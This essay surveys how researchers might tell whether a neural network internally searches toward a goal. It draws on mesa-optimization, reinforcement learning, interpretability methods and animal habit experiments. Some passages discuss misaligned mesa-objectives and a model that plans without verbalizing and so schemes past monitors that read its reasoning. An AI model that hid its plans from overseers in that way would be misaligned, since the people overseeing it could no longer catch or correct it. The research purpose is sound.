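# What evidence would show that a neural network is internally searching toward a goal

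## What it means to search toward a goal, and what can pass for it

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output. For example, it might turn a chess position into a move, or the opening of a sentence into the next word. Programmers choose the network's general shape and a way of scoring its outputs. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, until the scores are good. Nobody writes the procedure that leads from input to output, and it can't be read directly from the numbers afterwards.

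Suppose a neural network plays a chess move whose benefit appears only several moves later. It may have worked through possible continuations and picked the move with the best outcome. Or training may have given it an enormous stock of good responses, letting it pick the right one from the arrangement of the pieces alone. The two processes can produce identical behavior.

Psychologists had much the same argument about rats. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes the dispute in the first half of the twentieth century. Stimulus-response theorists compared learning to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Edward Tolman held that the rat forms a map of the maze and uses it to find its way. Both sides accepted that practised rats reach the food faster and with fewer errors, so watching more rats improve at more mazes could not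 settle the dispute.

### Why AI researchers ask

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the question its present form in AI safety. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible values of the network's parameters. Sometimes the network that training finds is an optimizer too. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and calls its objective the *mesa-objective*.

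"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by what happens inside it, and uses a bottle cap as an example of something that doesn't qualify. The cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no optimization, since the person who designed it did the searching.

Training can favour networks that search because working out a good answer can take fewer resources than memorizing one for every situation, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. But the goal such a network searches toward, its mesa-objective, only has to agree with the training score on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze and is trained only in mazes with red doors. In those mazes, an agent that tries to reach a door earns the same reward as one that tries to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the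 trained agent may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door.

Many safety measures for language models rely on reading what a model writes while it reasons. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model that plans without putting the plan into words could scheme without alerting whoever reads the text.

Evidence that a network searches would not by itself show that it is dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

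### The four parts of a search

A system that searches generates more than one course of action, predicts where each leads, evaluates the results, and chooses one based on that evaluation. A very small maze is enough to illustrate these four steps.

```
start ── left ───> room A ──> a box worth 4, or a box worth 1
      └─ right ──> room B ──> a box worth 3, or a box worth 0
```

The agent turns left or right, then opens one box in the room it has reached. A searcher generates the four possible routes, predicts which box each one leads to, and scores the boxes 4, 1, 3 and 0. It then turns left, because that is the first step on the route to the box that scored 4.

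It need not write out four complete routes. The search can also run backward from the ends of the tree, as Dolan and Dayan note. The best that room A offers is 4 and the best that room B offers is 3, so left is worth 4 and right is worth 3. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, has a general formula for this, which Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, set out as follows:

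V\*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

V\*(s) is the best total reward that the agent can expect from state s. R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and P(s′ | s, a), the *transition model*, is the probability that a leads to state s′. The sum runs over every possible s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the little maze every P is 0 or 1, and with γ set to 1 the formula gives the start a value of 4. An agent is *model-based* if it computes values from a transition model, and *model-free* if it learns values or actions directly from experience, without one.

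Planning means choosing an action by forming and evaluating possible future actions at the time of the decision. The term is looser than search, which is the fullest form of planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that can be tested on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Under this definition, the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be guided by them when it acts. The definition is deliberately loose in allowing any method of prediction. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually reserve "planning" for programs such as MuZero, which plays games using a separate model of its environment and a hand-written procedure that searches through that model. A network trained by model-free methods has no such separate part, but "model-free"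 describes only how it was trained, so it may still have learned to plan.

Bush and colleagues' three conditions combine two of the four parts of a search, prediction and evaluation, and require less of the first and last parts. An agent can meet all three conditions by forming a single plan, checking that it works and following it, without comparing plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes planning from search in the same way. It defines a plan as a sequence of actions that the agent intends to take, and a search algorithm as one that considers many plans, evaluates them by their predicted outcomes and picks the best.

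The words "at the time of the decision" also matter because an agent can use a model earlier, between decisions or during training, to improve its stored values, and then choose by looking them up. Reinforcement learning researchers call this earlier use of the model background planning, and a network that benefited from it need not plan when it acts.

Search that a network learned in training would probably look different from search that a programmer wrote, so an investigator who expects a tidy list of complete routes could miss it. NicholasKees and janus (2022) observe in *Searching for Search* that people seldom list candidates and score them one by one. A chess master sees groups of pieces as single units, which shrinks the problem, and looks for threats that any good move must answer. In the maze, an agent seeking more than 3 can rule out room B at once, which halves the candidates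 without examining either route through it. The architecture also affects what form search can take. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. This limits how many sequential steps can go into a single output, and the network may have to learn the same evaluating machinery again for each layer that uses it.

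### Other ways to turn left

Turning left at the start of the maze is weak evidence of search, because several cheaper mechanisms do it too.

The simplest thing that can pass for search is a *cached policy*, a stored mapping from situations to actions, such as "at the start, go left" and "in room A, open the better box." The animal counterpart is a *habit*, a response that a situation triggers because of past training. In Dolan and Dayan's account, goal-directed behaviour reflects knowledge of what an action leads to and a present desire for that outcome, whereas a habit no longer depends on the outcome's current value.

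A cached policy can be extremely good, so a network that plays chess very well may or may not be searching internally. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues tested a transformer on chess, where, as they note, brute-force memorization is futile. It learned to approximate a strong search-based engine, and according to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) it reached grandmaster strength without search. "Amortized" means that the searching was done in advance, during training. "Without search" means only that no program outside the network tries out moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a network of similar design and strength, and their results led them to suggest that Ruoss's network may also look ahead or search internally.

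*Stored action values* are a little richer. The agent keeps one number for "left" and one for "right", and takes the larger. It can learn these numbers by temporal-difference learning, which nudges the value of each state toward the reward just received plus the value of the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ R(s, a) + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

where α sets the size of the nudge. Once the agent has opened the better box in room A often enough, that room's value approaches 4. After that, merely stepping from the start into room A pulls the value of going left toward 4. The agent ends up comparing a stored 4 with a stored 3. So it has candidates, an evaluation and a selection, three of the four parts of a search. It lacks the prediction, since the number 4 contains no trace of a room or a box. (Read literally, Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer might let this agent in; the four-part definition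 keeps it out.)

Researchers use the word "habit" for both stored values and direct links from stimulus to response. In both cases, according to the editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, past rewards, rather than current goals, drive the response. Long training can produce habits that are easier to mistake for goal-directed search. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, warn that an animal which repeatedly meets the same few versions of a task may learn to recognise each version and attach a habit to it. If the maze only ever came with the 4 on the left or the 4 on the right, an agent could learn "this is the left version, go left" and appear very flexible.

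The *successor representation* comes closest to search without being search. It stores, for each state, how often every other state is likely to follow. Values then come from a single multiplication:

V = M r

Here r lists the immediate reward in each state, V lists the resulting values, and M is a square table. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to state s′ by an agent that starts in s and keeps to its usual policy, with a visit t steps away counting as γ^t of a visit. *Reward Bases* shows where the table comes from. Let T hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step under that policy. The value of a state is the reward there, plus the discounted reward expected one step on, then two steps on, and so forth:

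V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r

The expression in brackets is M, and the identity matrix I stands for the present state. The maze has seven states (the start, two rooms and four boxes), so M is a 7 × 7 matrix with 49 entries.

Suppose the agent learned M by wandering at random, with γ again set to 1. From room A, the expected number of visits to each box is 0.5, so the room's value is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Room B's value is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so left has the higher value. If the agent had instead learned M while always opening the better box, the values would be 4 and 3, and left would still have the higher value.

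This agent chooses by multiplying and adding, without generating any routes. Russek and colleagues show that it can still adjust at once to some changes of reward, but not to a newly blocked corridor, because M blends many steps together and doesn't keep the individual steps that would need to change. Someone looking inside a network could therefore find both M, which holds a lot of information about the future, and r, which explicitly records what counts as good, without having found search.

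A policy can also take the goal as an input. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes agents whose policy maps a state and a goal to an action, whereas an ordinary policy maps only a state to an action. In this maze, such an agent turns right when asked for the 3 and left when asked for the 4. A table with four lines would cover every request at the start, and if a large network replaces the table, these methods can generalize to combinations of state and action not seen in training. NicholasKees and janus suggest that a general-purpose search should be "retargetable", meaning that its target can change while the rest of the machinery stays the same. That is a sensible property to look for, but a policy with a goal input has something very like it.

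Finally, an agent may *look ahead along a single line*. It represents "left, room A, the 4", finds the result acceptable and turns left without considering room B. The agent does predict an outcome and use the prediction to choose its action. Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead and reserve "search" for comparing several lines. A case where the first line turns out well can't distinguish look-ahead from search, because an agent that would have considered room B after a disappointing result behaves the same way.

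Real systems mix these mechanisms. Strong chess engines search ahead and then rely on stored evaluations of the positions they reach. An agent in the maze could likewise search one step ahead, to the two rooms, and retrieve their values, 4 and 3, from memory. For many networks, then, the sensible question will be how much of a decision depends on search.

### Instruments for looking inside

An *activation* is a number that a network computes while it processes one input. The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusted, stay the same from input to input. Activations come in *layers*, each computed from the ones before. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, and each layer has 768 activations for every square of the board. Researchers who study the internals of networks usually assume that activations encode the variables of a computation, that successive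 layers combine them in structured circuits, and that the circuits carry out algorithms that people can describe to some extent. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out these working assumptions.

Some networks are *recurrent*, meaning they run the same layers again on their own earlier activations. The Sokoban network of Bush and colleagues has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each run is called a recurrent step, or tick. Recurrence suits search well because the same layers can evaluate one candidate after another.

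A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from activations. To build one for the maze, a researcher would record the network's activations at the start of many mazes, label each recording with the box the agent later opened, and fit the classifier to predict the label. A linear probe gives each possible answer k the score w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of fitted weights, and predicts the answer with the highest score.

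High probe accuracy could mean that the network has computed where it is going, or that the probe computed this itself from a description of the maze. To test for the second possibility, Bush and colleagues fitted comparison probes to the raw board, and Jenner and colleagues fitted theirs to a copy of the network with random weights. Even a probe that passes such checks may be tracking the wrong property. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe for "king safety" in chess that might instead be tracking the number of pieces on the board. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the information in a form that the probe cannot detect.

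*Activation patching* tests whether the activations at a chosen place in a network affect its output. An experimenter could use two mazes, the original and a copy in which the 4 has become a 0, so that the best first step is now to the right. The experimenter runs the network on the original but replaces its activations at one chosen place with those from a run on the copy. If the network now turns right, that place carried information about the box that affects the network's choice. The two mazes should differ in only one detail that matters a great deal, because otherwise too many activations will differ between the runs.

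A bigger effect is not always better evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined methods that learn which part of a network's state to copy. Copying that part often changes the output more than copying the entire state, even though the entire state includes that part. They traced most of the excess to the learning objective, which rewards large effects.

*Ablation* is a cruder method in which the researcher removes a component, or sets it to zero, and sees what stops working. Removing almost any component may make a network perform worse, so a drop in performance proves little by itself. A good ablation study also removes comparable components that should not matter and checks that this has little effect.

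### Three claims that often pass for one

Saying that a network plans can mean that it represents the future, that it searches, or that it searches toward a particular goal. Evidence for one of these claims is not enough to establish the next.

A model can represent its future outputs without planning. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many upcoming numbers from its activations, even though the model would not be planning. They therefore require that a representation of a later word cause the model to write that word and also affect the words before it, as when a representation of "accountant" leads the model to write "an" instead of "a". This is a much better standard, and meeting it shows a useful kind of look-ahead, but a model could meet it even if it never had a second candidate for the later word.

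To show search in the maze, an investigator has to show that the network computed that turning right leads to room B and how good that result is, and that comparing it with room A decided the move. If an edit to the activations makes the 3 count as a 5 and the agent then turns right, that is some evidence of search, but a successor representation would react in the same way if the edit reached its stored rewards. Further evidence has to come from the steps before the choice, where a searching network should represent candidate routes and their predicted results. Published work often lacks this evidence. Jenner and colleagues state that they tested a single line of play; Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that the same engine's network considers several. Taufeeque and colleagues were confident that their Sokoban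 network has a plan that causes its actions, but much less confident that it searches.

Whether a network searches is a separate question from what goal it searches toward. Behaviour alone always suggests some goal, because an observer can describe any system as pursuing whatever it does. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal an observer would infer the *behavioural objective*. By that standard even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The *mesa-objective* is the quantity that the internal search uses to compare options. Suppose an agent in the maze does search, and the box worth 4 was always red during training. The agent may rank routes by reward or by redness, and every training run would look the same. If we then paint the box worth 1 red and the box worth 4 blue, an agent that ranks by reward still opens the box worth 4, while one that ranks by redness opens the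 box worth 1, even though it searches just as competently.

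## Testing whether behaviour follows a change of goal or consequence

An agent that works out each choice anew should choose differently as soon as it learns that an outcome has lost its value or that an action now leads somewhere else, while an agent that relies on a stored response will keep giving it until new experience gradually weakens it. Psychologists have based tests on this difference for most of a century. The tests require only behavioural data, so an investigator can run them before looking inside a network.

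### Tolman's mazes

*From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* recounts that Clark Hull, a leading figure in the stimulus-response theory that Tolman attacked, wanted to calculate the exact probability of each response on each trial from quantities such as "habit strength". Reward strengthened habits, so the theory predicted that a rat that had wandered through a maze without ever finding food there would have learned nothing from it.

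In the latent-learning experiments, rats explored a maze that held no reward. When food later appeared, they learned the way to it faster than rats that were new to the maze. Dolan and Dayan also describe a version in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a salt solution, and the experimenters later deprived them of salt. The rats that had worked for the salt solution then pressed more than the others, even though the lever no longer delivered anything. They had learned, before they needed salt, that the lever supplied it.

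These results are evidence against the simplest stimulus-response theories, though perhaps weaker evidence than students are often told. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks, counts it as an error to say that the experiments proved unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. The experiments also don't prove that the rats were searching internally. A rat could learn a successor representation, the table M of expected future visits, while every reward is still zero, and use it as soon as food appears. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning with artificial agents that learn in this way.

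Tolman and Honzik's detour maze is a harder test because it changes which paths lead to the food. Three paths ran from the start to the food. Path 1 was the shortest and path 3 the longest, and paths 1 and 2 joined for the last stretch. In training, a block often closed path 1 before the join, and the rats learned to turn back and take path 2. Then the experimenters moved the block to the shared stretch, which closed both paths. After running up path 1 and meeting the block, the rats tended to turn back and take path 3, even though they had practised taking path 2.

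Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, put 40 simulated rats through this protocol, with 168 training trials and then seven with the block in its new place. Their model spreads a signal backward from the food through a learned graph of places until a block stops it. This amounts to a simple search. The simulated rats also preferred path 3, so search is enough to produce the behaviour, but this doesn't show that the real rats searched.

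The result from Tolman's most famous maze has been harder to replicate. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish taught rats a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and offered 18 new paths that fanned out in different directions. Path 6 led almost straight to where the food had been. Of 53 rats, 19 (36%) took Path 6, and nine took the next most popular path. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews the 13 published studies that used the design, which include 47 experiments. Animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments, and they favoured paths next to the old route in 32%.

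The original experiment also had a lamp behind the food, the only light in the room, so a rat could have headed for the light. Two later studies with people concluded that their subjects relied on a cue like this, although it rarely explained what rats did. Tolman's group also scored the choices oddly. If a rat chose one of the six leftmost paths, which led away from the food, they counted its second choice. Duvelle and Grieves don't think any of these quirks fully explains why others failed to repeat the result.

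A plus-shaped maze gives a cleaner contrast. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes a rat that starts from the south arm and learns to turn right, into the east arm, for food. The experimenter then starts it from the north arm. A rat that has learned a place turns left and reaches the east arm again, as trained rats often do. A rat that has learned a movement turns right and ends up in the west arm, as rats with much more training may do. The maze therefore detects one kind of habit, although knowing a place isn't the same as searching.

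### Changing what the outcome is worth

Mazes make it hard to control what an animal senses. Dolan and Dayan add that animals may have specialised mechanisms for processing geometry, or may simply approach whatever attracts them. The next generation of experimenters used levers instead.

Adams and Dickinson published the classic *outcome devaluation* experiment in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. In a separate phase, the rats ate pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several pairings they ate fewer pellets. A comparison group also had the pellets and the illness, but at different times, so these rats had no reason to associate the two. All the rats then went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing, and the rats with the aversion pressed it less than the others.

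The test is informative because the lever no longer delivers pellets, so the rat never experiences pressing followed by something nasty. To press less than a rat without the aversion, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. If the lever still delivered pellets, ordinary trial-and-error learning could explain a drop in pressing, because each bad pellet would lower the stored value of pressing. Pressing fades in both groups when no pellets arrive, so the result is the difference between the groups.

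Adams then found that the amount of training matters. Smith and Graybiel report that moderately trained rats pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had kept practising long after mastering the task went on pressing for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists take that persistence as the mark of a habit. Habits can also form without long training when rewards become available after varying lengths of time, so that extra presses bring few extra rewards.

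Many experimenters now use two actions and two rewards. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes a version in which a rat might press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, then get its fill of one of them. A rat that is merely tired or less hungry should slow down on both actions. If it slows down only on the action that earns the reward it has had its fill of, this shows that it connects each action with its own result. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) cites a study of this design in which rats cut back selectively even after extensive training, so overtraining doesn't reliably produce habits in rats either.

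### Changing what the action does

*Contingency degradation* leaves the reward as good as it was and breaks its connection with the action. After a rat has learned to press for food, the experimenter also delivers food when the rat hasn't pressed. An animal that tracks what its pressing achieves should press less. Researchers measure the connection as a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

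In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) trained people with a reward probability of 0.6 for pressing and 0 for not pressing, so ΔP, the difference between the two, was 0.6. In the test the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3. Each block lasted two minutes and gave one chance to respond per second. Constant pressing therefore earns about 72 rewards per block in both training and the test, while never pressing earns none in training and about 108 in the test.

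Molinero and colleagues chose a negative ΔP because some earlier studies had only weakened the connection between pressing and reward. If pressing has no downside and ΔP falls from 0.6 to 0.3, someone who wants as many rewards as possible should keep pressing as before, and an experimenter could mistake this for habit.

The procedure is weaker than devaluation in one respect, because people and rats learn the new arrangement through experience, which can also update their stored action values. A slow decline in pressing may therefore reflect only the relearning of those values.

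### The decision tree under two changes

The little maze shows which mechanisms each kind of change can expose. Room A, on the left, has boxes worth 4 and 1, and room B, on the right, has boxes worth 3 and 0. The agent has learned the maze and turns left.

In *reward revaluation*, the value of one box drops from 4 to 0, and the agent learns this by opening only that box, without walking to it from the start. An agent that searches compares the best box now in each room, worth 1 in A and 3 in B, and turns right. An agent that uses stored action values still has 4 for left and 3 for right, so it turns left, as does an agent with a cached policy. An agent with a successor representation only has to update one number in its list of rewards. If it learned M by wandering at random, it now values room A at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and room B at 1.5, so it also turns right.

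In *transition revaluation*, the experimenter restores the 4 and swaps the contents of the two rooms. The experimenter then places the agent directly in room A, where it finds the boxes worth 3 and 0, and then directly in room B, where it finds those worth 4 and 1. The agent makes no turn at the start during this stage. A searcher returned to the start combines what it already knew, that right leads to room B, with what it just learned, that room B holds the 4, and turns right.

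The successor representation fails here. An agent with no transition model can't predict which room a turn leads to, so it needs a row of M for each turn. Being placed in the rooms changed the rows for the rooms, but the agent has not turned left or right since, so the rows for the turns are out of date. The row for "left" still lists half a visit to the box worth 4 and half a visit to the box worth 1, for a value of 2.5. The row for "right" still gives 1.5, so the agent turns left.

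If the same agent can predict just one step ahead, it looks up the rooms' fresh rows instead and passes the test. The test can catch such an agent only if the change lies further ahead than the agent can predict.

Some changes of reward also defeat a successor representation. Suppose the agent learned M while always opening the better box, and the experimenter puts 10 in the empty box in room B and shows it to the agent. The row for "right" contains no visits to that box, so the 10 is multiplied by zero. Right stays at 3, left stays at 4, and the agent misses the best reward in the maze. With M learned in this way, the results are:

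| Mechanism | The 4 falls to 0 | The rooms exchange contents | The empty box gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | switches to right | switches to right | switches to right |
| Cached policy or stored action values | stays left | stays left | stays left |
| Successor representation | switches to right | stays left | stays left |

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested this contrast in people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes how such an experiment runs. Participants first see two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then see each sequence only from the second stimulus onward. In one condition the two rewards are swapped, and in the other the two final stimuli are swapped but each keeps its reward. Participants then choose between the two opening stimuli, which they haven't seen since the first phase. Either change reverses the correct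 choice, so a difference between the conditions can't come from one answer being easier to give.

Researchers had traditionally taken success in either condition as a sign of model-based learning. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that Momennejad's participants had the trouble that a successor representation predicts, both when transitions changed and when a change called for a new policy. Momennejad's group called this a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". The participants had trouble but did not fail outright, so people may well combine a stored table with some search.

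An agent could pass a transition revaluation test without searching at the moment of choice. Between the second phase and the choice, it could rehearse the old step from the start to room B and update its table, so that it only has to look up the answer when it chooses. The two-step task, which tests a related contrast over a long series of quick choices, has other problems.

### Why persistence does not prove habit

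In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show the overtraining effect in people. Participants pressed keys for two snack foods, for one day or for three, then ate one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that food, while the three-day group kept pressing. Three later teams, led by de Wit, Pool and Gera, found no effect of extra training. Pool's and Gera's teams noticed that most participants in both groups had hardly changed their pressing, and proposed that a single day is enough to form a habit.

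Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat it during the test and could save it for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, out of embarrassment or to get home sooner.

In one experiment, 107 students earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth cash. They trained for either two blocks on one day or twelve blocks over three days. They then read that one of the two rewards would now reduce their earnings. Longer training did not make people more likely to keep pressing for the reward that now cost them money. A statistical analysis classed 71 of the 107 as clearly adapting to the change, and most of the other 36 adapted somewhat. The 71 included 40 of the 52 students with long training but only 31 of the 55 with short training, whereas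 habit theory predicts that longer training makes people less likely to adapt.

People who rated the devalued reward as less unpleasant also changed their pressing less. The correlation between the two measures was 0.32, and reanalysis of Pool's and Gera's data gave 0.20 and 0.28. Ratings measure wanting only roughly, which would shrink any correlation, but these modest figures could also reflect some real habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had also predicted that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed group, but two groups fit the data better. There is a good case that weak devaluation can look like habit, but it is less certain that it explains all the persistence in the earlier studies.

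Contingency degradation has done no better at detecting human habits. In the first of Molinero and colleagues' three experiments, 50 people had 24 training blocks with one cue and six with another, spread over three days. They pressed about 0.9 times a second in training. When pressing became counterproductive, they slowed to 0.38 presses a second for the overtrained cue and 0.36 for the other. Results from each person's first test block alone hinted that overtraining had made people more persistent, but the team did not find this effect when they repeated the experiment with 147 people.

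The people who kept pressing tended to be those who still believed that pressing produced the reward. A person who acts on a false belief about consequences is still pursuing a goal. The design also makes that belief easy to keep. Pressing is followed by the reward 60% of the time in both training and the test, so a person who never pauses gets no sign that anything has changed.

Animals can also fail to learn that an outcome has changed in value. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* describes rats that learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry and were tested when less hungry. They pressed as much as hungry rats did unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. Until then, it seems, they had not learned that the pellets were worth less to them. Poisoning has a similar limit, since a rat can refuse the food before the aversion is complete,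 as Eder and Dignath point out. A rat may also keep pressing a lever that gives no food for a while, to check whether it still gives none.

A test can also miss a habit that a person is suppressing. Molinero and colleagues cite work by Hardwick's group in which people made habitual errors when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare a response, but not when they had longer. In a study by Luque's group, three days of training left traces of habit that appeared under a half-second limit but not when people had four seconds. Three days may therefore be enough to form a habit that a test without time pressure can't detect.

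A shallow search can also make an agent persist in its old behaviour. An agent that searches one step ahead and then relies on the rooms' stored values will still turn left after the box worth 4 has been emptied, because it compares two predicted futures using an outdated value for one of them. An agent may also ignore a change in reward because it is searching toward a different goal that was only correlated with reward in training.

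### The same tests on a frozen network

An experimenter can freeze a network's weights so that nothing in the test alters what training stored, which serves the same purpose as the empty lever. Networks with memory need a further control. A recurrent network carries activations from one step to the next, and a language model can use everything earlier in its text, so both can adapt within an episode while their weights stay fixed. The experimenter should clear that memory, make the change and score only the first attempt.

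A frozen network can take in a change of reward only through its input or its memory, whereas a rat can taste the pellet. If the input shows the value of each box, the experimenter can change that value. If the network has memory, the experimenter can place it at one box, let it observe the new reward, and then move it to the start without clearing its memory. The second method is closer to the animal experiments because the network has to connect the new reward with a turn it has not taken since observing it.

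Some changes don't appear in a network's input, so it can't respond to them. A chess network usually receives the position but no description of the rules. If somebody changed how knights move, it would go on choosing moves for ordinary chess, however much it searched. An investigator would learn as little from that failure as from the rats that had not yet eaten pellets on a fuller stomach. In Sokoban, the walls and targets are part of the input, so adding a wall across a corridor is a fair test of whether the network finds a detour.

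If the change is visible to the network, a goal-conditioned policy can pass on the first attempt without searching. A network trained on thousands of mazes with the values always displayed has often seen room A hold 0 and 1, and a new goal is just another input to it. If each of the four boxes can hold any whole number from 0 to 4, there are 625 possible mazes, and a table could cover them all. With ten boxes there are almost ten million, which is too many for a simple table in practice, but a policy that has learned good general rules could still handle them without search.

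The experimenter can make such a policy more likely to fail by withholding certain combinations during training and then testing on them. For example, a test can pair a familiar goal with a familiar layout when the two never appeared together in training. If the network has fetched the red box only from room A, it may have learned to go left whenever the goal is the red box. If so, it will still go left when the box is in room B.

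The test is harder still to pass when two changes interact. Emptying the box worth 4 makes right the better turn, and so does swapping the contents of the two rooms. After both changes, left is better again, because room A now has a 3 and room B has nothing better than a 1. A network that trained on each change separately, and learned to go right in response to either, should be even more likely to go right when it meets both. But a network that works out the consequences should go left. A network that ignored the changes would also go left, so the result counts only if the same network turns right for each change alone.

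Testing on longer routes also helps. If every training maze needs two decisions and the test maze needs four, rules that work for two may fail, although a search with limited depth may fail as well. Failures on held-out mazes need their own comparison group, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did. The experimenter can make an equally unfamiliar change that leaves the best turn the same, such as replacing the 1 in room A with a 2, if the network has never seen that value there. If the network also fails on this maze, it may be failing because the maze is unfamiliar, and its failures on the other changes provide little evidence about whether it searches.

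## The two-step task and the habits that imitate planning in it

Outcome devaluation gives only a few informative choices per subject, because the subject soon begins to learn from the test itself. Neuroscientists need many more to relate planning to brain activity. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published the *two-step task*, which gives a couple of hundred informative choices per person, and it became the main way to separate planning from habit in people. Researchers have since used it on rats and artificial networks, and have also found several ways its results can mislead.

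### One reward, two lessons

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes the original design. Every trial has two choices. The first might be between a green button and a blue button. The green button leads to a green room on 70% of trials, a *common* transition, and to a blue room on the other 30%, a *rare* one. For the blue button, the percentages are reversed. Each room then offers two further options. Each of the four options gives a reward with its own probability, which drifts slowly between 0.25 and 0.75, so the subject has to keep learning. The transition probabilities stay the same.

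The most informative trials are those on which a reward follows a rare transition. Say the subject presses green, lands in the blue room anyway, picks an option and gets a reward. The value of the blue room rises by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7. A planner works out the value of each button from the rooms it leads to:

Q(green) = 0.7 V(green room) + 0.3 V(blue room)

Q(blue) = 0.3 V(green room) + 0.7 V(blue room)

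The green button's value rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the blue button's by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the planner's preference shifts by 0.08 toward blue, the button it did not press. A simple model-free learner instead raises the value of the button it pressed. If its stored value for green was 0.5 and it moves that value 40% of the way toward each new result, green rises to 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7, and the learner is more likely to press green again.

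Researchers summarise the data as *stay probabilities*, which measure how often the subject repeats its first choice after each kind of trial:

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | stays more | stays more |
| Rare transition, reward | stays more | stays less |
| Common transition, no reward | stays less | stays less |
| Rare transition, no reward | stays less | stays more |

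Only the reward matters to the model-free learner, but for the planner the effect of a reward depends on the transition. This interaction between reward and transition became the standard sign of planning. People usually show both patterns, so researchers often fit a hybrid model in which the value of each button is w times the planner's value plus (1 − w) times the model-free value. They interpret w as the share of planning. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses such a hybrid as a baseline.

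Even a perfect planner searches very little in the two-step task. It compares two candidates by looking one step ahead and retrieving the stored values of the rooms.

### Planning that barely pays

In the original task, planning brings almost no extra reward. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a model-free learner and a planner, each with its settings tuned to collect as much reward as possible. The model-free learner was rewarded on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that pressed the first button at random and learned only which option to take in each room.

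Part of the reason is that the right button is only slightly better than the wrong one. If the best option in one room is rewarded 60% of the time and the best in the other 50%, pressing the right button yields a reward 57% of the time and pressing the wrong one 53%. The rooms are often about that close, and the subject has to estimate the difference from a noisy series of wins and losses.

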